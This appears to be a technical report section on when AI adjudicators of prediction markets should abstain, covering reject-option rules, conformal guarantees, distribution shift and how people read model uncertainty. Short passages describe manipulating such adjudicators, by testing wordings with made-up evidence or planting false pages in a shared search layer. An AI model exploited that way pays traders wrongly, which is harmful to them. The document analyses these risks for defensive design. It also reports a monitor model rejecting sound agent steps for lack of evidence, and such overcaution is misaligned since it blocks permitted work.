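Once a platform has a confidence for each verdict, it needs a rule for acting on that confidence. C. K. Chow worked out the standard rule in 1970 for pattern-recognition machines that could decline to answer for a fixed penalty, which researchers call the reject option. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) gives the general form. For each question, the platform calculates the average loss from every possible answer. It gives the answer with the smallest average loss if that loss is below the penalty for declining, and otherwise it declines.

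If every wrong answer costs L and declining to answer costs ε, the model should answer only when its probability of being right is above 1 − ε/L. The same rule gives the threshold for paying out without a review, with ε equal to the average cost of a human ruling, c + hL.

The general form also works when mistakes have different costs. Suppose that wrongly refusing an insurance claim costs $30,000, wrongly paying one costs $10,000, and sending a claim to a human reviewer costs $600. If the claim is valid with probability q, refusing it costs 30,000q on average and paying it costs 10,000(1 − q). The model should refuse only when q is below 2%, pay only when q is above 94%, and send the claims in between to a reviewer.

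Chow assumed that the machine knows the true probabilities. According to *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010), Fumera and colleagues later showed that Chow's rule performs badly when the estimates are far off, and proposed using several thresholds related to the possible answers. This approach would suit an adjudicator that tends to answer NO when its search fails, because the platform could require more confidence for a NO than for a YES.

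### Coverage against accuracy

A higher cut-off usually makes the settled verdicts more accurate but lowers coverage. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* reports this trade-off for Kota's three-model panel. Kota ranked the 1,189 questions with unanimous verdicts first, ordered each group from most to least confident, and measured accuracy down the list. The last column can be calculated from the other two.

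| Questions settled | Accuracy of all settled verdicts | Accuracy of the verdicts just added |
|---|---|---|
| Top 50% | 97.5% | 97.5% |
| Top 75% | 90.1% | about 75% |
| All | 82.9% | about 61% |

Chow's rule applies to each verdict separately, so the last column matters more than the middle one. A platform that accepts 90% accuracy overall could settle three-quarters of the questions, but the last verdicts it adds to reach that share are right only 75% of the time. A verdict in the $10,000 market should be at least 94% likely to be right, so a platform applying that threshold should settle well under three-quarters of the questions.

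Some abstention is unavoidable if the model makes more errors than the platform can accept. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, gives the minimum. Let μ be the share of all questions the model gets wrong, α the highest acceptable error rate among the answers it gives, and s the share it answers. At most αs of its errors can be among the answered questions, and at most 1 − s among the others, so μ ≤ αs + (1 − s). Rearranging gives

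share declined ≥ (μ − α)/(1 − α)

Kota's panel was wrong on 17.1% of questions. Accepting only its unanimous, confident verdicts cut the error rate to 2.1%, but meant declining 53% of the questions. Using a signal that perfectly identified wrong answers, the panel could have reached the same error rate by declining only 15%. A better signal can bring the 53% down toward 15%, but only a more accurate model can lower the 15%. On one of Kotte's question sets, five small open models were wrong 80% of the time on average, so keeping errors below 10% of the answers given would mean declining at least 78% of the questions.

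### Choosing a cut-off on past questions

A platform could take past questions with known outcomes and pick the lowest cut-off at which the observed error rate meets its target. This fails about half the time, because some cut-offs meet the target by luck. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, use a stricter test:

1. Collect past cases with known answers, and record the model's answer and confidence for each.
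2. Choose the highest acceptable error rate, α, and the acceptable chance that the method fails, δ.
3. Start with a very high cut-off, such as 0.999. Count the n answers above it and the k wrong ones among them.
4. Find the highest error rate at which k or fewer errors in n answers would still have a probability of at least δ. This is the upper bound.
5. If the bound is no higher than α, lower the cut-off and repeat. Stop at the first failure and keep the last cut-off that passed.

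With a probability of at least 1 − δ, the error rate among future answers above that cut-off is then no higher than α.

Jung and colleagues tested this on models that judge which of two texts most people would prefer. They used 500 past cases, set δ to 10% and ran each test on 1,000 random splits of the data. "Success" in the table is the share of runs that met the target.

| Method | Summaries, 90% target: coverage | Success | Chatbot answers, 85% target: coverage | Success |
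|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, taking its confidence at face value | 89.6% | 42.0% | 95.2% | 0.1% |
| GPT-4, using the observed error rate | 57.7% | 47.5% | 60.9% | 54.4% |
| Three models, using the upper bound | 55.7% | 90.8% | 63.2% | 91.0% |

The guarantee reduced coverage only slightly, though the last row also differs in using three models. Mistral-7B, a small and cheap model, judged each case first. If its confidence fell below its cut-off, the case went to GPT-3.5, and then to GPT-4 if GPT-3.5's confidence was also too low. GPT-4 made only 17.5% of the judgments on chatbot answers. A market platform could use the same sequence, with people judging the cases that the last model leaves undecided.

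Annotators also disagreed more on the cases the models declined. On average, 82% of them sided with the majority, compared with 90% on the cases the models judged. This supports the worry that human reviewers make more mistakes on escalated questions than on ordinary ones.

The "right" answer in these tests is the one most people preferred, so the guarantee covers only agreement with people. A cut-off chosen using UMA's past rulings, such as those Wen and colleagues collected, would likewise guarantee only agreement with UMA.

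### How many past verdicts it takes

If a model's error rate is α, the chance that n verdicts are all correct is (1 − α)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is under 1%, a platform needs 299 verdicts without an error, the smallest n for which 0.99ⁿ is at most 0.05. One error raises the requirement to 473 verdicts, and two raise it to 628.

The panel made 12 errors in 563 unanimous, confident verdicts, so the 95% upper bound on the error rate for such verdicts is just under 3.5%. With ten times as many verdicts and the same share of errors, the bound would be about 2.5%.

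Testing several cut-offs makes it more likely that one will pass by chance. Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, correct for this by fixing a list of K cut-offs in advance and testing each at δ/K instead of δ. With 20 cut-offs, the number of error-free verdicts needed to show an error rate under 1% rises from 299 to 597, and the bound for 12 errors in 563 rises to about 4.5%. Jung and colleagues avoid the correction by testing cut-offs in a fixed order and stopping at the first failure. If no cut-off passes, Dong and Shinnou's method reports that the target is unattainable, and the platform should then send every question to people.

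The choice of formula matters as well. Dong and Shinnou also describe a simpler bound, named after the statistician Wassily Hoeffding:

observed error rate + √(ln(1/δ)/2n)

For the panel's 12 errors this gives 7.3%, twice the exact figure. Showing a rate under 1% this way would take about 15,000 verdicts without an error.

A low overall error rate can hide a high rate in one subject. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) finds that if a category makes up a share p of the cases, its error rate can be as high as α/p while the overall rate stays within α. If questions about companies make up 4% of settled verdicts and the overall limit is 1%, a quarter of the verdicts on companies could be wrong. A separate cut-off for each subject would prevent this, but each would need its own past verdicts. Kota's data contains only 50 questions about companies, and even if all 50 were answered correctly, they would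 support an upper bound on the error rate no lower than 5.8%.

### Conformal methods

Much of this work belongs to a family of techniques called conformal prediction. In the basic form, the model returns a set of answers chosen to contain the truth in, say, 90% of cases. For a market, the set can be YES, NO or both, and a platform might settle whenever the set contains a single answer.

The 90% guarantee applies to all questions together, not to the settled ones alone. Suppose that, out of 100 questions, the model returns both answers for 60 and a single answer for 40, and that ten of the 40 are wrong. The set contains the truth for 90 of the 100 questions, but a quarter of the settled verdicts are wrong. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) found this in practice. With a 10% target, this method answered 54% of inputs with one base model, and 24.5% of those answers were wrong. With another base model, it answered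 74%, and 12.1% were wrong. A platform should therefore limit the error rate among the verdicts it settles, as Jung and colleagues do.

### Why a guarantee can fail in a market

These guarantees assume that past and future questions are alike, as if someone had randomly split one set of questions into two. Dong and Shinnou also assume that the model and its settings stay the same.

*False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification* (2026) measures the effect of breaking only the first assumption, using software that classifies signals. When past and future cases were mixed at random, the cut-offs exceeded their error limit in at most 1% of trials. When the future cases came from groups absent from the past ones, the same method on the same data exceeded the limit in 9% to 30% of trials. A new kind of market would be such a group for Kota. Splitting Kota's data at random would also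 make the test too easy, because many of its markets supply more than one question and would have questions in both halves.

Small changes may do little harm. Jung and colleagues chose their cut-offs on answers from one set of chatbots and tested them on answers from others, and still met the target more than 90% of the time. Kotte made a much larger change, moving each cut-off to a different dataset, and 14 of 16 runs exceeded the 10% limit. In all of those runs, the models got at least 40% of the new questions wrong. *SHIFT-JEV* falls in between, with certified cut-offs that exceeded a 10% limit in three to six of 27 tests, where δ allowed about three.

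*Beyond Aggregate Risk* limits the rise in the error rate to the distance between the old and new mix of questions. If one in 20 of the questions being settled is of a kind the platform has never tested, a 1% error rate can rise to about 6%. Testing on fresh questions restores the guarantee.

A new model must also be tested again, because the old verdicts came from a different system. At the 13 minutes per question that FutureSearch's forecaster needed, 299 new checks would take about 65 hours. A platform can avoid this retesting by committing to a fixed open model, but if the model searches the web, the pages it finds still change.

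Traders are a harder problem, because they can choose the questions. Suppose a model misreads one wording in 100. Someone who tests 300 wordings on made-up evidence will find about three that it misreads, and can open markets on only those. Nearly every verdict in those markets could be wrong, even though the model's error rate on ordinary questions is 1%.

The markets with wrong verdicts can also hold most of the money. If a model decides 10 of 1,000 markets wrongly, and those 10 hold $1 million each while the rest hold $1,000 each, the error rate is 1% but 91% of the money goes to the wrong side.

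Planted evidence can defeat the panel's warning signals in a similar way. Kota notes that models sharing one search layer would all read the same false page. If the page convinces all three models, the verdict may be unanimous and confident, and the platform pays out. The vote splits, and people review the question, if it convinces only two. Kota proposes planting false documents in the evidence to measure this effect, but did not run the test. A cut-off chosen on past questions without planted evidence does not protect against it.

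A platform can keep adjusting its cut-off for abstaining as results come in. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) presents an algorithm for doing this when an opponent chooses the cases and feedback is only partial. Such algorithms limit the shortfall over a long series of decisions, so a platform could still decide one very large market wrongly.

Kotte also proves that no method that ever answers can guarantee its error rate if it learns the right answer only for questions it answered and the questions can change in any way. When Kotte's monitor was given the right answer to every question, including those it declined, it stayed within its error limit in all 16 runs by declining whenever the evidence was too weak. Market platforms have nearly the opposite gap, because people rule on the questions the model declines, but nobody rules on those it settles without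 a dispute unless the platform audits a sample.

### How two answers turn missing evidence into a NO

Most markets are about whether something happened. A report that it happened usually settles the question, but reports that something didn't happen are rare. A model that finds no report and has to choose will therefore answer NO. Kota's program also counted a tied vote as NO.

NO is often the right guess. In Kota's data, 41% of the outcomes were YES. Suppose a search finds the decisive report 80% of the time when the event has happened, and never finds a false one. When the search finds nothing, the chance that the event happened anyway is

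(0.41 × 0.2)/(0.41 × 0.2 + 0.59) = 12%

NO is then right 88% of the time, so a model that must choose should answer NO. But 88% is below the 94% threshold for the $10,000 market, so the platform should send the question to people. If the model can only answer YES or NO, the platform can't distinguish this NO from one based on a source stating that the event didn't happen.

*More Rejective, Not More Discriminative* (2026) found the same confusion in a model that approves or rejects an AI agent's steps before the agent takes them. In one set of tests, the model rejected 29 sound steps and cited a lack of evidence for 14 of them. If it had also had the option to defer, it might have done so in those 14 cases.

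### Forms of verdict

The table shows four ways a model might answer the market question of whether the S&P 500 would pass 6,699.99, for which Kota's models found only old forecasts. The probability in the table is an invented example.

| Form | Possible answer | What the platform can do |
|---|---|---|
| YES or NO | NO | Pay out |
| Third answer | Cannot tell | Hold the payment |
| Probability | 30% YES | Compare it with the threshold for that market |
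| Missing evidence | No index values from the contract period | Fetch the values and ask again |

A third answer helps only if the model uses it. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) summarizes earlier research in which large models tended to answer wrongly instead of abstaining when the context was insufficient, while small models sometimes abstained or erred even when the context was sufficient. Large models sometimes answer correctly from memory without enough context, but memory is little help with events after their training.

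A panel whose members can abstain also needs new rules for counting votes. Kota suggests that one YES and two abstentions should go to human reviewers instead of counting as a YES. Some of the panel's unanimous errors might then become a mix of votes and abstentions and trigger a review, though Kota hasn't tested how many would.

A single third answer, such as UMA's "Too Early", can also cover several different problems. If the event is unfinished, the model should wait. If its search failed, it should run a better one, and if the rule is unclear, the platform should decide. Kalshi's contract on the "top-ranked AI model" had an unclear rule because it didn't name a ranking. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* reports that the researchers excluded the contract from their betting agent's markets and raised the problem with Kalshi. An adjudicator could check for unclear rules before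 trading opens, when the platform can still change them.

A probability is the most flexible way to state doubt, because markets with different thresholds can all use the same number. It has to be calibrated, and the prompt must make clear whether it is the chance of YES or the chance that the verdict is right. A probability also doesn't explain why the model is unsure, since a model may report 50% either because good sources conflict or because it found none.

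A list of missing evidence explains the doubt and may let the platform resolve it without a vote. But models seldom request missing information. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) gave three models instructions for placing puzzle pieces, and some instructions matched more than one piece. The models requested clarification on only 3.5% to 16.7% of turns, so an adjudicator's output form should probably require an entry for missing evidence.

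### How people read a model's doubt

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested how well people can judge a model's confidence from its words. The 301 participants read questions with explanations written by GPT-3.5, PaLM2 or GPT-4o, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. They didn't see the model's internal confidence, which the researchers calculated from its token probabilities.

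When people read the models' ordinary explanations, they overestimated how often the answers were right. They were also worse than the models' internal confidence at telling right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers calls these the "calibration gap" and the "discrimination gap" in UC Irvine's (2025) account of the study, which appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence*.

A second experiment varied the length of the explanations and how much doubt they expressed. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the wording matched the model's internal confidence, both gaps narrowed. An adjudicator that writes a long justification for every verdict may therefore make its errors harder to notice.

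The researchers had picked questions with a wide range of model confidence, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time. People used to more accurate chatbots would overestimate these models on these questions, and the gap may be smaller on routine questions.

Poelitz and colleagues had 210 participants read a recorded exchange in which a model placed a puzzle piece, then decide whether to accept the move. With the model's ordinary message, participants accepted 78% of the wrong moves and couldn't tell them from correct ones. When the message described the piece precisely and the researchers added an expression of doubt to wrong moves only, participants accepted 36% of the wrong moves and still accepted 74% of the correct ones.

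No real system can identify exactly which of its moves are wrong. When the researchers based the warnings on the model's own uncertainty, acceptance of correct moves fell from 87% to 49%. Acceptance of wrong moves that carried no warning rose from 56% to 62%. That rise could be due to chance, but people may have taken the absence of a warning as a sign that the move was right. The participants judged recordings and had no money at stake, whereas a trader who could lose money on a verdict has more reason to check it carefully.

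### Whether a flag leads people to check

Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, recorded whether people checked an AI's answers. Each of 192 participants answered eight hard medical questions with help from an AI answer, which was wrong half the time. They could open the links the answer cited or search the web. One group saw no measure of uncertainty, and the others saw one for the whole answer, for each step of the reasoning or for each word.

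| Uncertainty shown | Opened a link | Searched the web | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.7% | 34.2% | 67.4% | 65.7% |
| For the whole answer | No significant change | No significant change | 65.7% | 61.7% |
| For each step | 31.8% | 24.7% | 66.9% | 64.6% |
| For each word | No significant change | No significant change | 73.0% | 64.8% |

None of the displays made people check more or answer more accurately. Showing doubt for each step reduced checking, perhaps because people treated the display as a substitute for it. One participant in that group saw no need to verify because the tool had summarized the key information. Marking individual words made people agree with the AI more often.

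The score for the whole answer most resembles the confidence figure a market might publish. Whether or not people saw this score, they reported searching the web more often when the AI was wrong. Those who saw it searched on 53% of the questions the AI got wrong and 38% of those it got right, compared with 57% and 48% for people who saw no score, so the pattern is weak evidence that the score directed their attention. The scores may have been too inaccurate to help, since models are often overconfident when they are wrong and the researchers didn't select the answers for accurate scores.

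A flag would not necessarily lead to a dispute on Polymarket either, because someone with no bet can expect to profit from disputing a proposal only if it is more than two-thirds likely to be wrong. Even the split verdicts of Kota's panel were wrong only 42% of the time. A platform that wants people to review flagged verdicts should therefore hold the payment and start the review itself, without waiting for a reader to object.

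### When flags are too frequent

Most flags are false alarms if most verdicts are right. By the earlier estimate for semantic entropy, when 5% of verdicts are wrong, flagging the most uncertain fifth catches about 59% of the errors. About one flagged verdict in seven is then wrong. If the model improves so that only 1% of verdicts are wrong, and the platform still flags a fifth of them, only about one flagged verdict in 33 is wrong. The platform should therefore flag fewer verdicts as the model improves, or reviewers will spend nearly all their time confirming correct ones.

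Reviewers may then stop reading carefully. Suppose they approve 30% of flagged verdicts unread and are wrong 1% of the time on the rest. If one flagged verdict in seven is wrong, their error rate rises from 1% to about 5%. In the $1,000,000 market, the average cost of a review rises from $15,000 to about $56,000, which is still less than the cost of paying out on the flagged verdict immediately.

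These experiments didn't follow people long enough to see whether they would start to ignore flags. Poelitz and colleagues cite a study by Rechkemmer and Yin in which people's acceptance of a model's answers depended more on the accuracy they had observed than on the model's stated confidence. Reviewers who see the model be right six times out of seven may well learn to trust it despite the flag.

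Showing reviewers the model's reasoning could make this worse. Kota cites an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. A platform could instead give reviewers the question, the resolution criteria and the sources, and reveal the model's verdict only after they have made their own decision.
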